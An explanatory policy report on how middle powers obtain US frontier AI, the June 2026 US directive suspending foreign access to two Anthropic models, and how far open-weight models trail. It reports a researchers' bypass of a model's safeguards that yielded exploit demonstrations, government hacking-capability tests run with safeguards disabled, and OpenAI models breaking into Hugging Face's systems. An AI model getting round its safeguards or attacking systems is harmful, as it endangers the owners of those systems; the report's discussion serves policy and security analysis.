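# Access guarantees and parity for middle powers' firms and consumers using US frontier AI

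## Which countries depend on US frontier models, and how do they get them?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The current ones come mainly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, American companies that keep the models on machines they control and sell access over the internet. Most of the world therefore imports the best AI as an online service, which the US government can cut off. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models. A government with no frontier developer of its own can ask for an access guarantee, which is a promise that supply to its users will continue, or for access parity, which is a promise that they will get the same models on the same terms as comparable American users.

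### Which countries count as middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. In writing about AI, the term more narrowly means a country with real economic or regulatory weight that hosts no developer of frontier models, such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada or Australia. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines the group this way, without regard to wealth, so its sample includes Kenya and Nigeria as well as much richer economies.

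Under their test, a country hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI. France and Canada are the borderline cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but according to published estimates, neither has reached the threshold.

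The threshold is a rough stand-in for capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public records of AI models and hardware, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-5, one of the leading models of 2025, which would put it below the threshold too. Epoch labels this estimate speculative. Most national models fall so far short that the exact threshold hardly matters. A consortium led by SK Telecom built the Korean model A.X K1 with state support. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the model has 33 billion parameters active at a time and a training corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, one pass through the corpus would take about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations,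 a fiftieth of the threshold.

Mistral and Cohere still matter as possible fallbacks and because France and Canada can regulate them directly, but both countries still depend on American suppliers. In *Import Imperatives*, an essay on how middle powers should buy AI, Anton Leicht calls the companies' strategy "fast following", meaning that they cheaply reproduce what has already worked at the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that Mistral also relies increasingly on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for financing and customers. Britain is home to Google DeepMind's headquarters, but the lab's parent company is American and Epoch counts its models as American.

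### How concentrated the supply is

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score. Using data running to about December 2025, Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. American models still led in mid-2026. Among models released up to June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both scored about 161, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, scored 153, though the margins of error overlap slightly.

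Other measures show a smaller gap. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the top American model just 2.7 per cent ahead of its nearest Chinese rival in March 2026. The two results may not conflict, because a percentage on one scale can't be converted into a gap in points on another. Neither result puts a third country close to the lead. The nearest is probably South Korea. Its science ministry counted eight Korean entries for 2025 on Epoch's list of notable models, a much looser category than frontier models, against 59 American and 35 Chinese, according to figures Brookings reported in September 2026.

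Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated on 27 October 2026, from customs and production records, that 72 per cent of the AI computing power chipmakers have delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, leaving roughly 18 per cent for everyone else. CNAS puts the two countries' combined share at 90 per cent, based on a May 2025 Epoch AI survey of large chip clusters that put about three-quarters of the capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The October estimate covers more than large clusters.

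Counting computing power by location also understates American control, since US companies own some of the data centres in Europe or Asia. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Several countries that build no frontier model have a larger share of their population using generative AI than the United States, which builds nearly all of them. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 70.1 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 in the United Arab Emirates were using generative AI, compared with 63.4 per cent in Singapore, 48.6 per cent in Norway and 47.8 per cent in France. The American figure was 31.3 per cent, which placed the United States 21st in Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). Microsoft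 estimates these shares from data sent back by its own products, adjusted for market share and internet access, and counts anyone who used any generative AI product in the period. The figures therefore measure how widespread use is, but not how much of it runs on American frontier models.

High costs keep countries that depend on US frontier models from building their own. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports from Epoch's modelling that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and that on this trend a single run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips, which the paper treats as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. The cost of matching older models falls quickly, so a determined state can build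 a model as capable as last year's, but by then the leading developers have better ones.

### Four channels of access

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it takes place on specialised chips in a data centre. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Customers of a closed model never receive a copy of the parameters. Users abroad reach closed frontier models in four main ways.

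| Channel | Who contracts with whom | Where the model runs | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscription | An individual with the developer or its local subsidiary | Data centres of the developer's choosing | The developer, or the US government by an order to the developer |
| Programming interface (API) | A firm or public body with the developer | As above, sometimes with a choice of region | As above |
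| Cloud platform | A customer with the cloud company, which has its own contract with the developer | The cloud company's data centres, often in a region the customer picks | The cloud company, the developer or the US government |
| National agreement | A government with the developer, sometimes with cloud companies or the US government as well | Whatever the deal provides, possibly the importing country's own soil | The developer or the US government, and the host state for equipment on its territory |

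A subscriber accepts standard terms and uses the model through an app. An API customer writes software that sends requests to the developer's servers and builds the answers into its own product, such as a bank's fraud checks or a hospital's record system. It therefore has far more to lose from an interruption. In both cases the developer sets the terms. Leicht complains that developers are still experimenting with their prices and range of models, that customers can seldom enforce the conditions of access, and that they have no guarantee of being able to switch suppliers easily.

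Cloud platforms appeal to large organisations, which often already have a contract with Amazon, Microsoft or Google and can add a model under the same billing and security arrangements. Many can also keep their data in a nearby region. But the events of June 2026 showed that these platforms are not an independent source of supply. Woodward and Rogoyski report that customers who reached Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same moment as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the company that supplied the model. Having a server in Frankfurt or Tokyo does not help a customer once the operator has lost permission to run the model on it. The affected customers usually had no contractual remedy.

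National agreements are the least developed of the four. Leicht proposes that governments sign long-term frameworks with the major developers, which would supply the state directly and set guarantees and conditions for private firms' contracts. He considers existing deals, such as OpenAI's country partnerships under its Stargate programme, mostly limited in scope and unsuited to supplying a whole economy. He thought the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States came closest, but it had stalled by the time he wrote.

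A deal of this sort can put the hardware inside the importing country without ending its dependence on American technology. Abu Dhabi's government sponsors a "sovereign" AI cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips on its own territory, but the American company Oracle operates it. Of the 185 government-backed AI projects that CNAS tracks worldwide, more than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. In CNAS's view, a national data centre moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

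Open-weight models are the exception to the last column of the table, since no supplier can recall a file that a user has already downloaded and runs locally. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that enough domestic capacity for sensitive government and infrastructure work would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a small fraction of the cost of frontier training. Users give up some quality, as Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Open-weight models are also often American. Of the 25 national projects that told CNAS or the public which model they had built on, 14 used Meta's Llama.

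### Why a country cannot stockpile access

Customers of a closed frontier model can neither keep a copy of it nor stockpile its output, so their access resembles electricity on a grid without batteries more than it resembles conventional software or oil. A firm that buys a conventional software licence gets a copy that runs on its own computers. The vendor spends almost nothing to serve one more buyer, and under a perpetual licence the program keeps working even if the vendor goes bankrupt. Oil is costly to supply, but a state can store enough to withstand an embargo for a few months. A closed frontier model generates an answer one token at a time, and every token requires another round of computation on expensive chips, so the service is available only while someone is running chips for the customer. A country cannot run next year's requests in advance because it does not know what they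 will be.

The chips that answer a Danish insurer's requests could also answer an American one's, or train the developer's next model, so the supplier has a reason to ration that a software vendor lacks. Leicht worries that exporters will move scarce capacity to whatever they value more, or restrict supply to keep prices up as an oil cartel does, and that they can always claim a shortage that no contract covers. He treats this as a separate danger from an outright cut-off. The remedy is also different, because using several suppliers and data centres helps when any one of them restricts supply.

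How tight capacity is remains debatable. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to users other than the frontier developers, so a company with money can still rent or buy more. But Anthropic and OpenAI are taking a growing share, and within a few years their growth may depend directly on how many chips the world can make. A developer can easily keep a promise of supply while it can expand by outbidding other users of chips, but this will become harder once every chip has a competing use inside the company.

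A country can store what it needs to run a fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to keep lawfully obtained open weights and the machines to run them, and Brookings suggests joint reserves of advanced chips. The capability these reserves provide is fixed, so it falls further behind the frontier each month.

### The three parties to a bargain

Importing governments want their economies and public services to be able to rely on the technology. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that adapting frontier AI to government and industry is the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead, and few ministries or manufacturers will rebuild their work around a service that might suddenly become unavailable.

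Woodward and Rogoyski observe that a growing volume of US developers' sales comes from users abroad, which makes withdrawing access commercially unattractive and gives those buyers some protection. But a developer will comply with the US government even if it loses sales.

The US government wants partner countries on its side in the technological contest with China. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for minerals, chips, computing power and models, which has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. But it is usually not a party to the contracts under which foreign customers use US models. A subscriber in Seoul buys access from a developer, and a bank in Toronto buys it from a cloud company, but neither seller can promise that the Commerce Department will allow that access.

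## What happened when Washington cut off foreign access in June 2026?

Until June 2026, the US Commerce Department had never used export controls to stop a developer from serving an AI model to foreigners. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners two models that the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans, and public access to one of them returned nearly three weeks later.

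### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), giving federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for inspecting new AI models. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still in development was a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability exceeds a classified threshold. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

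The order contains a clause against mandatory licensing, but it only stops agencies from treating this part of the order as authority for a licensing or preclearance scheme. Another clause expressly preserves the powers that Congress had already given agencies, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic added about 150 institutions in 15 countries to Project Glasswing, which lets vetted organisations use its Mythos models to find software flaws. The Korean institutions reportedly included Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK Hynix, the phone company SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency, according to SBS Star's *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls*.

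Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went on general sale. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests, and those that look dangerous, including many about hacking, go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

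Anthropic received the directive at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to suspend access by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. He gave no specifics about the danger. Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that it had to withdraw both models from all customers to be sure of complying, and that its older models would stay available. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts, and it argued that the directive met neither condition.

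### How serving a model became an export

US export control law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department usually does this by publishing a rule for all exporters, but it can also send an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company it needs a licence for particular transactions. The June directive was a letter of this kind, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had to stop exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person until it had a licence.

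Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's own regulations let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

Neither power obviously covers a customer who types a question and reads the answer. To apply them, the department had to treat the model as subject to export controls and remote use of it as an export. According to Mayer Brown, both steps were new. A January 2025 rule had extended controls to a model's weights (its parameters) but not to the model itself, and the Trump administration had already decided not to enforce that rule.

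The second step relied on the legal idea of a "release". Under US export rules, a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreign national has exported it, even if both are in the United States. An export control could therefore reach foreigners inside the country, including Anthropic's own staff. The directive applied the same idea to people using a model through an API, but API customers receive the model's answers and never see its parameters or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that authority.

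Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services. But the firm found no precedent for imposing a licence requirement on that basis on every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose.

Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic, so the developer itself had to stop providing the models. As a result, customers who used them through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms lost access too.

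### Why Americans lost the models too

The directive applied only to foreigners, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the directive also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a Canadian engineer working in Ohio. Business accounts make the problem harder, because a developer may know which company is sending requests but not which employee is behind them. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls to establish users' nationality.

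In June, American businesses lost access to the models along with everyone else, which probably added to the pressure for a quick settlement. If developers learn to sort users by nationality, a future order could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans.

### The safeguard flaw and the Korean phone company

Lutnick's letter gave little detail, so accounts of the reasons for the directive come from Anthropic and press reports. Anthropic's account is better documented. The company says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of them.

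Anthropic and the government agree that the bypass existed, but Anthropic disputes that it was serious. It says that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also says that no one had found a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department's technical staff had a better opinion of Fable 5 than the directive implied.

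The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work, so the product was slightly more restrictive for customers everywhere when access returned.

The other reported reason concerns a South Korean telecoms company's access to Mythos. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* recounts a Washington Post report of 15 June that cited two anonymous White House officials. They said the administration had been considering export controls on Anthropic's models for several weeks, and they connected this to the company's access. If they were right about the timing, the discussions began before Fable 5 was on sale, so the Amazon report cannot be the whole explanation.

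Wired, also relying on unnamed people, identified the company as SK Telecom. Those people said that US officials were worried about the company's alleged ties to China, and that Amazon's findings appear to have added to the worry, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *The Korean Telecom Giant At the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy*. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the Wired report, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access shortly after the Glasswing expansion. Anthropic did so immediately, and at that point no one had threatened export controls.

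There is little public evidence tying SK Telecom itself to China, where it earned about $1.9 million in 2024 and had seven employees. Its parent, SK Group, has much larger Chinese interests, including in semiconductors and energy. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* notes that SK Telecom denied having any China connections. All three of South Korea's big phone companies dismissed any link to the directive.

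Two news organisations reported that a Korean company's access had alarmed the White House, but all their sources were anonymous and some may have been the same people. That alarm would also explain only part of what happened. SK Telecom had already lost Mythos by 12 June, and a dispute about one Glasswing member is no reason to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. The dispute more plausibly explains why officials no longer trusted Anthropic when Amazon's findings arrived. The Post reported that the episode had damaged the administration's trust in Anthropic, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. Relations were already poor. In March, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two fell out over limits on military use of its models.

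### How access came back

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. According to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), he cited "significant progress" in the talks and allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 returned first despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could vet each organisation that received it.

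The letter also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so in practice the department now restricted access by employer rather than nationality. A French engineer at an approved American company could use Mythos 5 again, but a French company in Glasswing could not.

On the same day, OpenAI restricted a new model without being ordered to. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company was releasing its GPT-5.6 series first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had told officials which partners were taking part. The limit applied even to the cheapest model in the series. A single anonymous source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said that the request came from the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy, and that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.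 TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), citing a report in The Information, goes further than OpenAI did and says that the administration was approving customers case by case.

OpenAI complained that a process like this keeps the best tools from users, including partners abroad, and should not become the norm. However, no customer lost a product they were already using, and the wait was short. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the restrictions.

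The Commerce Department withdrew its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Its letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on the release of current and future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Anthropic also publicly promised to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and significant computing power for government testing and research.

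Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but at first only through Anthropic's own apps and API. Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms had to wait longer. Glasswing's foreign members also had to wait for Mythos 5, the restricted model, even after the legal controls ended. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international partners could have it again.

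Officials have described their role inconsistently. Lutnick wrote on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to GovCon Wire. A week later, a White House official told Axios that the government had not cleared GPT-5.6, because "no such permission is required or granted" and the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies. Only Anthropic was under a legal order, but OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after its main competitor had lost two products overnight, which probably influenced its decision. However, Axios's source said OpenAI had started working with officials on the release before the directive.

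### What foreign customers lost

The damage to most foreign customers was probably modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short for many companies to build anything important on it, and customers could return to Opus 4.8 or buy from another developer. An order against a model that banks and hospitals had used for a year would have done much more harm, and nothing in the legal reasoning would have prevented one.

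Glasswing's foreign members had a stronger complaint. They were using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and Fable 5's safeguards make it a poor substitute for that work. The Korean members lost access to Mythos within days of joining. Meanwhile, attackers could keep looking for the same weaknesses with the tools they already had.

Anthropic apologised to its customers, whose contracts usually offered no remedy. At least one customer, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the US government rather than Anthropic. It asked the court to set the directive aside, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the department's statutory powers. The department withdrew the controls within weeks, which probably made it less likely that a judge would decide whether remote access to a model counts as an export.

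### How allied governments responded

The directive surprised allied governments just before G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called it a wake-up call and described frontier models as critical infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Many avoided criticising the United States directly. But Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset" at the different treatment of non-American users.

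President Macron, who hosted the summit, led the public effort to get the models back. He called it a "good thing" that US officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but criticised their reaction as "strictly nationalist", the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026). He said he had pleaded forcefully with the Americans not to keep the best AI to themselves, and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access off like a light. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made a softer case at a lunch with the leaders and AI executives. She argued that safe access to the best models was in Europeans' and Americans' "mutual interest" because they use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems, according to The National (2026).

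The most concrete idea was to give selected "trusted partners" outside the United States access to the restricted models. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that the leaders had discussed such a plan (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the leaders did not discuss the directive, but Macron's account and the Reuters report contradict this. It also says that nothing conclusive came of the meeting, which looks right. A White House official offered only "an open line of communication with our allies", according to The Jerusalem Post's version of the Reuters story (2026). The leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (techpartner.news,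 *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

The "trusted partners" in Lutnick's second letter, which came nine days after the summit, were American organisations. Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated the settlement that restored Fable 5, and the allies had no formal part in the talks. RUSI describes the Europeans at Evian as trying to join a conversation between the White House and a company.

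Governments also turned to their own industries. Macron promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for what they called the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission had presented a package on technological sovereignty earlier in June, before the directive, which then gave supporters of such policies an actual shutdown to cite.

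## How much does a country lose by using the second-best model?

A government that can manage almost as well without American frontier models has little reason to concede much for an access guarantee, and it can leave the talks if the terms are too demanding. Otherwise, it has to accept most of what the developers and Washington offer. The loss from using an alternative depends on how far it trails the American models and how much that gap matters to a bank, a ministry or a power company. Researchers measured the gap fairly well during 2026, but they still disagree about how much it matters.

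### Carnegie's four scenarios

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Carnegie Endowment, argues that a middle power should base its choices on the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. Each of these two variables can be high or low, which gives four scenarios.

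Fast progress and a large premium on using the best model produce what Winter-Levy and colleagues call "Chokepoint World". In this scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can copy, because the results depend on enormous computing power and the developers have learned to guard their methods. The United States keeps its lead in chips, so it has the incentive and the capacity to restrict access. Allied government agencies might negotiate some access to the strongest systems, but the public would get very little.

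Judging by the names of the other three scenarios, "Tiered Access" combines a large premium with slower progress, "Transform or Die" combines a small premium with fast progress, and "Adopt for Advantage" combines a small premium with slow progress.

An access guarantee matters most when the premium is large, because users then have no comparable model to switch to. It would be worth the most in Chokepoint World, but it would also be hardest to keep there, because national security agencies would most want to withhold the models that give a country the greatest advantage. If progress is slower, a country that loses access for six months misses less. Where the premium is small, a guarantee mainly saves firms the trouble of switching, and a government would do better to focus on getting firms and agencies to use the models they can already obtain.

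### The case that small gaps matter

Anton Leicht, who is also at Carnegie, expects AI to speed up international competition and shrink margins until a small difference in model capability decides which firm wins. He thinks whole national industries could end up in a position similar to high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily on infrastructure to save microseconds. The comparison probably exaggerates the loss for an ordinary manufacturer, because the second-fastest trader often earns nothing from a trade, while most companies also compete on price, location and reputation.

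Companies and citizens with good AI can produce regulatory filings, legal challenges and synthetic media faster than government officials with weaker tools can process them. If a US order cut off all foreigners from the best models, most of the people writing to a ministry would lose access along with the ministry itself. The danger is greater from multinationals that can do the work in their American offices.

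Leicht's argument is strongest on cyber defence. Attackers can steal models, get around safeguards or download open-weight models, so a country's adversaries may have near-frontier models even if the country does not. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which researchers used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to attack the Firefox browser. The model turned security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

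Defenders with access to the best closed models can find such weaknesses months before attackers get an equally capable open-weight model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this lag as preparation time in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). A country that relies on open-weight models loses that head start because it gets each new capability on the same day as the attackers.

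A country using the second-best model can still defend itself against cyberattacks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 in its defence when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Woodward and Rogoyski say that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which an organisation can fix without a frontier model.

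Leicht himself doubts that a lag of a few months always does much harm. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he gave the example of an American firm that discovers a new material a few months before its European rivals. If they all need 24 months to bring a product to market, the head start hardly matters. It would matter more if the American firm could patent the discovery first, or if automated factories let it build, test and improve products much faster. He expects the economic harm to be tolerable at first and worries more about countries gradually losing power relative to the United States.

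### The case that they matter less

In *Three theses on AI value capture*, Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect model developers to keep only a small part of the value their models create, because businesses can switch developers by changing a setting and cheap open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge. When they wrote, MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Chip and memory makers have much more power over prices. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect most of the remaining value to go to organisations that use the models.

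Even if this argument about who profits is right, a country could still lose a lot by using a weaker model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also argue that a lack of intelligence seldom holds an organisation back. A tax authority can use existing models to compare declarations and flag likely fraud. But officials must justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal, and a better model does little to speed that up. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think replacing a six-month-old model with the newest one brings only a small gain in such work. They point to American hospitals, which the US government spent $27 billion digitising from 2009. More than a decade later, doctors were spending about half their day on the digital records.

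They make a large exception for coding, where a better model clearly helps. But second-best models have improved at coding too. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had taken Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

An essay from the research group Forethought argues that a model creates economic value only in combination with factories, labour, expertise, suppliers and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI developers capture only a small part of the gains, much of the rest should go to other countries. This supports the view that access alone could keep middle powers prosperous, but it assumes they have frontier models to combine with their factories. The essay treats losing access to those models as dire for national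 security.

Leicht and Garicano disagree mainly about how fast organisations can change. If a company needs two years to rebuild its work around AI, it loses little by using a model that is four months behind. Once it has finished rebuilding, or once AI agents can do most of the rebuilding, it starts to benefit from a better model almost immediately.

### How many months behind?

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by how much earlier a closed model first reached the open-weight model's test score. By this measure, open-weight models have been three to four months behind on general ability in 2026. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap at eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind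 Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found on 3 December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier.

Some tests show a longer lag. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's visual reasoning test, which uses photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests probably understate the lag. A company that uses an open-weight model for work unlike any published test will probably be more than three months behind.

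Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts the lag in months into a difference in what models can do. It uses data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in the hours a person would need. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4.4 months and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup>, or 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight model can. In September 2026, both kinds of model could do tasks of less than eight hours, but they differed on tasks of eight to 12 hours.

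If closed models improved twice as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would rise to about three. Carnegie's two variables are therefore connected, because the same lag puts users further behind when progress is faster. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also estimates that open-weight models are improving faster than closed ones on this measure, which would eventually eliminate the gap. Epoch AI's broader index does not show this trend, with an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026.

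### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its parameters by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability and reported the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. Each attack is scored in stages, from crashing the program to running any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. But Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the strongest models reached in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

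The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven of ten.

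The assessment was preliminary. The testers could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They estimated Kimi K3's overall ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate has a wide margin of error. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was built to contain a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company once someone had given it a way in.

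The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers don't get that performance. Fable 5, for example, passes many hacking requests to an older model. In cyber security, the advantage that paying customers get is therefore smaller than the one measured in the tests. Organisations that can use models never put on general sale get the rest.

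Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its parameters in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither completed the hardest one. Anyone could therefore download a model with roughly the hacking ability that the US government had withheld from foreigners five months earlier. But by December, Anthropic had a more capable model than Mythos 5.

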